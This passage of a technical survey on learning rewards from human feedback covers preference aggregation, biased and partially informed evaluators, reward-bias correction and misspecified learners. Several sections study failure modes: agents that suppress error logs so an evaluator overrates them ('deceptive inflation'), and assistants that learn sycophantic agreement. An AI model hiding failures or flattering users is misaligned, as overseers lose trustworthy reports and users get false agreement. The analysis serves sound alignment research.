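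Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, covers this case for a version of the method that clips the learned rewards. In what they describe as a representative regime, the distortion is of order λB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the density ratio between the distribution of compared responses and the reference policy. If no ratio exceeds 1,000, B is about 7. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order λ, which is the best possible up to a constant. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from reward learning itself.

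A company can therefore avoid the exponential loss by clipping rewards and comparing responses from its reference policy, but the part that grows with λ remains whichever pairs it chooses, as long as each person provides one anonymous comparison.

### Longer lists and richer representations

Asking raters to choose from more than two responses is meant to gather more information with little extra effort. The usual model for these choices extends Bradley–Terry and assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, point out that text violates this assumption because many responses are nearly the same. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, the model predicts that adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" reduces the share who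 choose "dog" from a half to a third, even though "feline" only duplicates "cat".

In the main example, 60 per cent of people prefer concise answers, 40 per cent prefer verbose ones, and nobody cares about differences within each type. In simulations, policies trained on pairs learned to always be concise, as the majority prefers, but policies trained on longer lists learned to always be verbose.

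The reversal can happen when a list of four has three concise answers and one verbose one. If both types had the same reward, the model would predict a concise choice 75 per cent of the time. Raters choose a concise answer only 60 per cent of the time, so the fit gives concise answers a reward 0.69 lower than verbose ones. With three verbose answers and one concise one, the error would favour concise answers. A pair with one answer of each type can't cause this problem, since equal rewards predict an even split. The earlier result that fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates holds only if people's choices are independent of irrelevant alternatives.

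A more capable reward model does not resolve disagreements between people either. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study reward models that compute a score from a list of a response's features. They split the model's excess prediction loss exactly into an *embedding loss*, which comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish, and an *agreement cost*, which comes from comparisons that no single reward can fit all at once.

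For example, suppose a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each in two-thirds of comparisons. To fit all three rates, each response would need a reward 0.69 higher than the next one around the cycle, which is impossible. All of the excess loss is embedding loss if the representation merges responses 1 and 3, which hides the cycle, and agreement cost if it separates all three, which reveals the cycle.

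The total in this example is about 0.038 in both cases because the best reward is constant either way. A finer representation can express every reward that a coarser one can, so with a flexible enough score, refining the representation cannot increase the best achievable loss. Yet in experiments on synthetic data, jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of features, presumably because of limited data or a restricted score function. The richer model gains nothing from the comparisons in a cycle, whatever its size.

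### Information that rankings leave out

The simplest remedy, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is to have raters declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the three-query example, A and C would tie on the first two queries, and B and C on the third. With half a point for a tie, C would get 4.5 points and A would get 3. However, the designer has to know what counts as a significant difference, and Zhao and colleagues expect the remedy to work mainly on tasks where success is close to all-or-nothing.

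Numerical scores supply the strengths of preference that rankings leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a number of scores proportional to log²|S₀| to the rankings is enough to keep the distortion below a constant. The scores must measure true utility on a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum propose money as that scale. Their raters state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and the learner fits reward differences to these amounts by least squares. With amounts for every prompt and every pair of responses, this method provably finds the model the developer would most prefer, assuming that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater.

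Whitfill and Slocum collected such amounts from five raters for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, though nobody actually paid. The raters reported that giving amounts took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. On held-out data, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices. This is partly to be expected, since only the first model had seen amounts in training. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how people use the scale but also any real difference in how much they care. This may be harmless for a developer with a single objective, but it would matter when the aim is to weigh students who need a grant against students who don't.

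A policy that has information about who is asking needs fewer trade-offs. For example, the chatbot could show grant information only to low-income students. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that conditions on membership in predefined, possibly overlapping groups. With one comparison per person, the policy approaches the optimal distortion bound in every group at once. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1 per cent of users requires about 100 times as much total data as the whole population would.

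The same lower bound applies within a group whose members disagree. The distortion approaches 1 if nearly all members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires the company to know each person's group during both training and use, and it assumes that everyone has the same λ.

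A company could also estimate a separate reward for each person and average the rewards. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that if everyone's utility is linear in the same known features, finding the policy with the highest weighted average utility is a linear optimisation problem. The method needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate their preferences, and someone has to choose the weights. The earlier problem of units also remains, because a careful rater gets more influence than a careless one with the same values.

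A company without identities or scores can at least try to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to return a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In 2023 they tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score on 25 per cent of *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. The method has to assume a shape for the distributions and treats the utilities of two responses as independent, because comparisons alone do not determine either property. The cautious score would also be lower for the grant information, because people disagree about it.

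Remedies that give weight to strong preferences also give people a reason to exaggerate. Even Borda count has this weakness. If the third query in the first example represented a person who prefers B, then C, then A, that person could raise C to a tie with A by claiming to like C best. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules under which nobody gains by lying, such as taking a majority vote on each query or following one person chosen at random. Both rules work by ignoring how strongly people feel. In the college example, a majority vote would leave out the grant information, and following a random person would provide it one time in five.

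## Evaluators whose errors point in one direction

The students who voted against grant information were right about their own preferences, and the harm came from pooling their votes with other people's. Evaluators can also misjudge responses, for example by overlooking a bug or being swayed by flattery. If their mistakes are random, the learner mainly needs more labels, but mistakes that consistently favour certain responses make it converge on a policy other than the intended one.

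### Random errors and consistent ones

In the running example, the honest response H, the flattering response S and the bad response U have true rewards of 1, 0 and −2. Suppose that raters accidentally click the wrong button in a fraction q of comparisons, whichever response is better. If H would otherwise win with probability p, it now wins with probability

q + (1 − 2q)p.

At q = 0.2, H beats S in 64 per cent of comparisons instead of 73. A learner that doesn't account for the slips infers a reward difference of 0.57 instead of 1. At β = 1 its policy produces H about 73 per cent of the time instead of 80, though it still ranks the responses correctly. If q is known and below a half, the learner can solve the formula for p and recover the true difference. The correction makes the estimate less precise, so the learner needs about three times as many labels at q = 0.2 and about 30 times as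 many at q = 0.4.

The learner can estimate q from the labels if raters compare all three responses. At q = 0.2, the apparent differences are 0.57 between H and S, 0.99 between S and U, and 1.22 between H and U. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between H and U should equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.56. The learner can detect the slips from this mismatch, and correcting for q = 0.2 removes the mismatch.

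The raters who enjoy flattery, whose labels lead to a policy that flatters 64 per cent of the time, make no random errors, but they value S at 2 more than it is worth. Their labels imply differences of −1 between H and S, 4 between S and U, and 3 between H and U, which are consistent because −1 + 4 = 3. Accurate raters would give the same labels if S were really worth 2, so no consistency check can expose the bias. A held-out test would also show an excellent fit, because the held-out labels have the same bias. A learner could correct the bias by subtracting 2 from S's reward, but that number would have to come from somewhere other than the labels.

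Working conditions can slant people's judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgements depend on states such as stress or fatigue. If these effects are independent and centred on the true preference, they behave much like accidental slips. For example, a rater who overrates S by 2 half the time and underrates it by 2 the other half prefers H in 61 per cent of comparisons. The difference estimated from those comparisons is 0.45, which is smaller than the true difference but has the right sign. If stress pushes judgements the same way for months, averaging does not remove the effect.

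Shared conditions can also correlate the raters' errors. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,000 raters is only as precise as the average of about 20 independent ones, and hiring more raters barely improves it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer all this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data yet. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and much less from preference ranking.

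### An evaluator who sees only the log

Evaluators with good values and sound reasoning can still make consistent errors if they see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An agent produces a trajectory τ with total reward G(τ), but the evaluator sees only an observation O(τ), such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief B(τ′|o), the probability of each trajectory τ′ that could have produced the observation o, and compares observations by the average reward under this belief.

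A naive learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant, the *observation return*

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′|O(τ)) G(τ′),

which is how good the trajectory looks. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the highest average G, written J. (There is no KL penalty here, so π* is simply the policy with the highest J.) The same holds for DPO, whose implicit reward also converges to G_obs.

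For each trajectory, let the overestimation error be the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not, and let the underestimation error be the amount by which it falls short. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues define two ways for a learned policy π to go wrong relative to π*:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The policy looks better than π*, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
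- **Overjustification:** E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy is worse.

Neither definition requires any intention to mislead. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

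Their theorem applies when each trajectory always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, and π* maximises J but not J_obs, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that, for every policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

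In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. A successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failure subtracts 5 if the log shows the error and 6 if the agent has suppressed the error message. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table shows two cases, which differ in the chance that the installation works and in how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure after such a log.

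| After the drivers, the agent | True value (50% chance of success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% chance of success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50 per cent, the agent should try CUDA and log any error, but the naive learner chooses to hide errors. A logged failure brings the total to −4. The evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5, and so values it at −2. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 but lowers the true total by 1. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The learner stops preferring to hide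 errors only when the evaluator thinks that a silent log conceals a failure more than 83 per cent of the time.

A more suspicious evaluator does not help in the other case, where the installation will probably fail and the agent should stop. Stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator distrusts more than a visible failure, so the learned policy tries CUDA anyway. This is overjustification, and it lowers the return by 3.5. With a less suspicious evaluator, the learned policy would hide errors instead. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because if the installation fails, hiding errors leaves the same log as stopping, and if it works, the log shows a success.

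More comparisons would only make the estimate of G_obs more precise. The errors would cancel if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, since J_obs would then equal J, but such an evaluator would hardly need the log. Some of the setup's assumptions make learning easier than it would be in practice. The evaluator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the log depends only on what happened, whereas a real agent can write its own account of its work.

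### When the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs

A learner that knows B can look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices as judgements about what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues work out how much this reveals. The total reward G̃ fits unlimited comparisons exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. For every possible observation, G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, and it is a total of rewards for individual states. They call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine G up to the harmless constant.

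Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their rewards, which is 10. Rewards of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 0 for a success with error messages on and 20 for a success with them off. Under the second pair, at a 50 per cent chance of success, hiding errors seems to be worth 8 and logging them −1.5. A learner that adopted the second pair would therefore hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is exactly right.

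A companion example has no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, which adds 5 to the reward if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails. The quiet option logs only errors. A verbose option also reports success, but the evaluator dislikes long logs, so a verbose success adds only 4. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the quiet option is best. The naive learner never chooses it, because a quiet success leaves the same log as no attempt, and stopping avoids the risk of a visible failure. If the evaluator thinks that a silent log means success more than 30 per cent of the time, the learned policy stops after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Below 30 per cent, it uses the verbose option so that the log shows any success.

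Here the learner can infer the value of stopping from the other logs, because they show the loss from a failure and the value of Python separately. Suppose the evaluator rates a silent log 4.5 above the value of stopping and believes that silence means success 90 per cent of the time. The learner can then calculate that a quiet success adds 4.5/0.9 = 5, and it chooses the quiet option.

Lang and colleagues tested both learners with a simulated evaluator, using exact choice probabilities and ten training runs per setting. The naive learner failed in all four settings. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in all but one, the CUDA example with a 50 per cent chance of success, where it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute its correct choice in the other CUDA setting to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too.

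They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. How small the error must be depends on the example. If the evaluator thinks that silence means success 10 per cent of the time, it rates the silent log only 0.5 above stopping. A learner that assumes 15 per cent then values a quiet success at 3.3 instead of 5. This is less than the 4 for a verbose success, so the learner goes back to verbose logs.

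### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a simpler model in which people judge by a limited number of features, since nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Each trajectory τ has a list of true feature strengths λ(τ), and the evaluator assigns a list of believed strengths ε(o) to each observation o. If the evaluator gives the features weights w, the trajectory's true value is λ(τ)·w, but the evaluator rates it ε(o)·w. The model also covers people who see everything but fail to understand part of it.

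If the learner knows λ and ε, the ambiguity consists of the changes in w that leave every rating the same but alter the value of some trajectory. The ambiguity disappears if every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed in, because the trajectory's value is then the same weighted sum of the ratings. When nothing is known about w in advance, this condition is also necessary.

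In their example, a programmer evaluates blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid block contains a vulnerability that the programmer does not notice. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, the block is worth −3, but the programmer rates it 2. A naive learner treats 2 as the block's true value. A learner that accounts for the oversight avoids this mistake. But if the programmer notices no vulnerability in any block, the ratings provide no evidence of how bad one would be, and a positive weight on vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as a negative one.

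One more block can resolve this. If the programmer spots a vulnerability in another valid block and rates it −3, the learner subtracts the 2 for validity and infers the correct weight of −5, even if the programmer still overlooks the vulnerability in the earlier block. For a naive learner, the second rating would only contradict the first, because the two blocks have the same features but ratings of 2 and −3.

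Prior knowledge about the weights can replace some of the ratings. In another example, a child's ratings of stories depend on four features, so the learner normally needs ratings of four suitably different stories. If the learner starts with the information that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories can be enough.

A developer would not know anyone's features or beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is good enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. A broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it needs more varied feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a capable language model, perhaps prompted to consider each item as a typical human evaluator would. They call this part of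 the proposal speculative and have not tested it.

### A slant on some prompts only

An evaluator may be reliable on most topics but biased on a few. Suppose raters reward flattery too much on the 5 per cent of prompts where users state a mistaken belief. On these prompts the policy scores 0.23 instead of the intended 0.71. The average over all prompts falls by only 0.024, so a developer who looks at average scores could easily miss the problem.

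Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper by a single author, asks how much harm such a slant can do. On a fraction α of contexts, called hard, there are two possible worlds with different rewards. The labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Labels on all other contexts are coin tosses. The number γ is the average reward that depends on choosing correctly on the hard contexts. Gaikwad proves that, after n queries, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

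(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it halves about every 170 queries, and after 2,000 queries it is below a ten-thousandth of γ. A bound of this form shows that learning takes time when hard contexts are rare and labels are weak. It doesn't show that a gap remains, although the paper is subtitled *Why the Gap Always Wins* and calls the result a finite-sample impossibility.

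The gap does remain in the paper's two-action simulation example, for a reason that the bound does not capture. Suppose action a is better in one world and action b is better in the other. In the world where a is better, labels favour a with probability ½ + ε. In the world where b is better, they favour b with probability ½ − ε, so they again favour a with probability ½ + ε. The learner sees the same labels in both worlds, so its loss in at least one of them is at least γ/2, however many queries it makes.

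This also undermines Gaikwad's proposed remedy in that example, which assumes that knowing which contexts are hard is enough because a majority vote over the labels there would identify the world. The vote favours *a* in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them. The learner needs labels on the hard contexts from someone known to be right more often than wrong. About 230 labels that are right 60 per cent of the time would identify the world with at least 99 per cent certainty.

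### Inconsistent ratings in real data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both kinds of error in two public data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people rate items on a scale up to 100. They selected pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 were. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 281 pairs of PluriHarms ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings, 17 per cent differed by more than 30 points.

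In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median consistency rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. This inconsistency therefore has a direction, whereas random inconsistency would mainly increase the number of ratings a company needs. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

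These numbers show that the choice of annotators affects the target, but they don't show which target is correct. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is unlikely to have a 15-point inconsistency, so part of the correlation may come from the limits of the scale. Consistent annotators can also share a bias, like the raters who overvalue flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect people who interpret "helpful" differently but apply their own interpretation reliably. They also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

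### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer can adjust the reward to remove a known bias, but this can make the policy worse if the reward contains other errors. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses under the reference policy, and β = 1.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the policy | Learned reward with a length penalty | Share of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
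| Long and accurate | 1 | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0 | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |
| Short and accurate | 1 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |

The learned reward overrates length and confidence by 2 each. A length penalty of 2 exactly corrects the long answer's reward. But the two errors had partly offset each other, and without the inflated reward for length, the policy shifts to the confident wrong answer. The average true reward falls from 0.76 to 0.42, below the reference policy's 0.67.

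Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar pattern in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a public reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, using four random seeds for each. As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change, though the experiment does not fully establish how. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training shifted the policy towards another feature that the reward model favours, but penalising length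 might also reduce accuracy directly.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although it is related to response length. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

A test on a fixed set of responses may not detect such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that differ only in the reference policy. Every measurement on the test set is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. But the same correction works cleanly in one case, works with side effects in another, replaces one bias with another in a third, and lowers the true reward without introducing a replacement bias in the last. The trained policy's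 responses depend on the reference policy, so they may not resemble those in the test set.

The problem also appeared when they re-examined a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length across a whole data set. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But choosing the best of several answers depends on comparisons within a prompt. In these comparisons, the four most advanced reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the negative correlation was stronger than the positive one had been before the correction.

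Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the true reward and several possible biases on the outputs of the policy trained with the corrected reward. These measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes for the biases measured. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed did this fully. Twelve reported higher true reward on the trained policy's outputs but did not report the full set of side effects.

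### Biases that accompany quality

A learned reward can favour an irrelevant feature even if the evaluator does not. To create such a case, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness. They paired the best and worst answers to each prompt to form a comparison.

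In 41 per cent of these comparisons, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12 per cent. A survey with human raters gave similar figures of 36 and 1.3 per cent. However, when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on its rankings still gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77 per cent of such pairs.

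Optimisation amplified the difference. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on the learned reward raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19 to 100 per cent. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. The answers also beat those of the starting model more often, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen steady improvement. Choosing the best answer also amplified nine other biases that the researchers had trained into models in the same way, including sexism and the promotion of particular brands.

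The judgements behind these comparisons were reasonable, since the answers that mentioned "AI" were better. As with the earlier comparisons of long accurate responses with short inaccurate ones, the data didn't show which feature led to the preference. Reward models from other developers had no bias towards the keyword, but they also selected more answers with "AI" as the number of candidates grew, because they selected the better answers. A better reward model therefore can't solve the problem if the policy rarely produces a good answer without the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer similar in quality, the amplification disappeared.

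## A learner with a wrong model of its feedback

In the keyword experiment, more varied answers would have shown that raters cared about quality, not the word "AI". Some learners could not draw that conclusion from any data, because every explanation they can represent is wrong. This problem, called *misspecification*, can lead to a wrong policy even when the evaluators make no consistent errors. The learner's behavior affects its feedback, which in turn affects which wrong explanation it adopts. Economists have studied this loop since the 1970s, mostly with firms and workers as the learners.

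### Beliefs that the learner never tests

Suppose an assistant always agrees with users who are wrong. They approve 60 per cent of its answers, and it correctly expects this. It also believes that they would approve only 40 per cent of honest corrections, when in fact they would approve 90 per cent. Agreeing is the best policy given its beliefs, and since it never corrects anyone, it gets no evidence that its belief about corrections is wrong. In a *self-confirming equilibrium* like this one, the learner is right about the results of the actions it takes but can be wrong about the others.

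If the assistant can represent the two approval rates separately, it can discover its error by trying a few corrections. Users would approve about 18 of the first 20, which would be very unlikely if the approval rate were 40 per cent. This is a coverage problem, like that of the rare good response that the learner stopped producing after it lost its first comparison.

### The best fit among wrong models

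Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for learners that may be wrong even about the actions they do take. Let Q(y|a) be the true probability of feedback y after action a, and let Q_θ(y|a) be its probability under model θ. The misfit of a model is

K(π,θ) = Σ_a π(a) KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)),

where the weights π(a) are how often the policy takes each action. A policy π is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief over the available models satisfies two requirements:

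- Every model that the belief considers possible has the lowest misfit K(π,θ) of all available models.
- Every action that π takes maximises expected reward under the belief.

The KL divergence appears here because of Bayes' rule. After t observations, the odds of a model against a better-fitting one have shrunk by a factor of about e^(tΔ), where Δ is the difference in misfit. If Δ is 0.01, that factor is about 22,000 after 1,000 observations. The learner therefore becomes nearly certain of the best available model, even if that model fits badly.

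If the available models include the true one, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also determine the results of every action, including those the learner avoids, a single learner's equilibrium policy is the best policy. When the true model is not available, the learner can stay wrong even about the results of actions it takes all the time.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, and neither praise nor criticism has any effect. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and decline by as much after praise, because of regression to the mean. An instructor who does not allow for this concludes that criticism works and praise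 does harm, and in equilibrium criticises even some good performances. The instructor already uses both actions, so trying both does not correct the mistaken belief.

A wrong model can also lead to the right policy. In another of their examples, a worker pays a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. If the worker mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate, they underestimate the tax on extra income and work too much, so the equilibrium is misaligned. If they instead fit a straight line with a free intercept to their incomes and taxes, its slope gives the correct average marginal rate at the incomes they earn, and they choose the best level of effort even though their model is still wrong.

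Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions, at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium exists, although it may require the learner to mix actions. They also prove, by adding small random shocks to the rewards, that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The same idea works for tasks with several steps. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses a version for Markov decision processes, in which the weights are the long-run shares of each state and action.

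However, the learner's behaviour may never settle. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) covers this case with sets of actions. A set is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits data generated by actions in the set. The actions in the largest such set are *Berk–Nash rationalisable*. Every action that the learner takes infinitely often belongs to this set, so if the set contains only one action, the learner converges to it. The set can also include actions that the learner eventually stops taking.

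### One number for honesty and agreement

Xu and colleagues apply these ideas to sycophancy. A user states a mistaken belief, and the assistant either agrees (S) or gives an honest correction (H). It then receives approval or disapproval. The true approval rates are p_S and p_H, and the assistant wants as much approval as possible. It can represent only models of the form

Q_θ(approval | S) = θ and Q_θ(approval | H) = 1 − θ.

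The single number θ measures how much users reward agreement. The assistant cannot represent a world in which users approve most answers of both kinds, or few of either. A simple reward model of this form is a logistic regression with no constant term and one feature, which is +1 for agreement and −1 for correction.

Under this model, an approved agreement and a rejected correction are equally strong evidence that users reward agreement. The best-fitting θ is therefore the share of interactions that end in one of these two ways:

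θ* = π(S)p_S + π(H)(1 − p_H).

The assistant agrees with the user if θ* is above 0.5 and corrects the user if it is below. When both approval rates are on the same side of 0.5, the answer depends on whether the share of sycophantic answers in the data is above or below the threshold

α* = (p_H − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1).

This gives four regions, apart from the boundaries between them.

| Approval rates | Learner with one number | Learner that knows both rates |
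|---|---|---|
| p_H above 0.5, p_S below | Always honest | Honest |
| p_S above 0.5, p_H below | Always sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Both above 0.5 | Either policy is stable; a sycophantic share above α* leads to sycophancy | Whichever has the higher rate |
| Both below 0.5 | Keeps switching; a sycophantic share above α* leads to honesty | Whichever has the higher rate |

A learner that knows both approval rates ends up honest whenever p_H > p_S. If all pairs of rates were equally likely, honesty would win more approval in half of them, but the learner with one number would be certain to end up honest in only a quarter. Xu and colleagues obtain the same regions for hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less fluent truth.

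### A learner that ignores 90 approvals out of 100

Suppose p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, so users prefer corrections and the threshold is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In a record of 1,000 interactions, the assistant gave the sycophantic answer 900 times and a correction 100 times. Users approved 540 of the sycophantic answers and rejected 10 of the corrections. The assistant counts these 550 responses as evidence that users reward agreement, so θ* = 0.55 and it continues to agree. It estimates that users approve 45 per cent of corrections, although they approved 90 of the 100 in its record.

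| Sycophantic share of the data | θ* | Predicted approval of S | Predicted approval of H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 60% | 40% | S |
| 90% | 0.55 | 55% | 45% | S |
| 80% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 70% | 0.45 | 45% | 55% | H |
| 50% | 0.35 | 35% | 65% | H |
| 0% | 0.10 | 10% | 90% | H |

If 70 per cent of the answers on record are sycophantic, the learner answers honestly instead. After another 1,000 interactions, all of them honest, the sycophantic share falls to 35 per cent, which strengthens the learner's belief that users reward corrections. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which the frequency of actions always moves towards the action that is currently optimal under the best-fitting belief. A sycophantic share of exactly 80 per cent is also an equilibrium, but any departure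 from it grows.

A fully sycophantic assistant predicts its own approval rate perfectly, so its equilibrium is also self-confirming. A learner with a separate rate for each action would leave this equilibrium after correcting a few users. But the learner with a single rate for all actions stays sycophantic even if it corrects one user in ten forever, and ten times as much data with the same mix of actions would leave θ* at 0.55.

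The same error can also keep an assistant honest. If p_S is 0.9 and p_H is 0.6, agreement gets more approval, but the threshold is 0.2, so an assistant that has corrected users more than 80 per cent of the time keeps correcting them. The wrong model makes the outcome depend on past behaviour but does not itself favour sycophancy.

### When neither answer wins much approval

If the approval rates for agreement (p_S) and correction (p_H) are both below 0.5, the assistant takes the feedback on each as evidence that users want the other. Suppose p_S is 0.2 and p_H is 0.4. Users disapprove 80 per cent of the time when the assistant always agrees, so it concludes that they want corrections and starts to correct them. Users then disapprove 60 per cent of the time, so it concludes that they want agreement.

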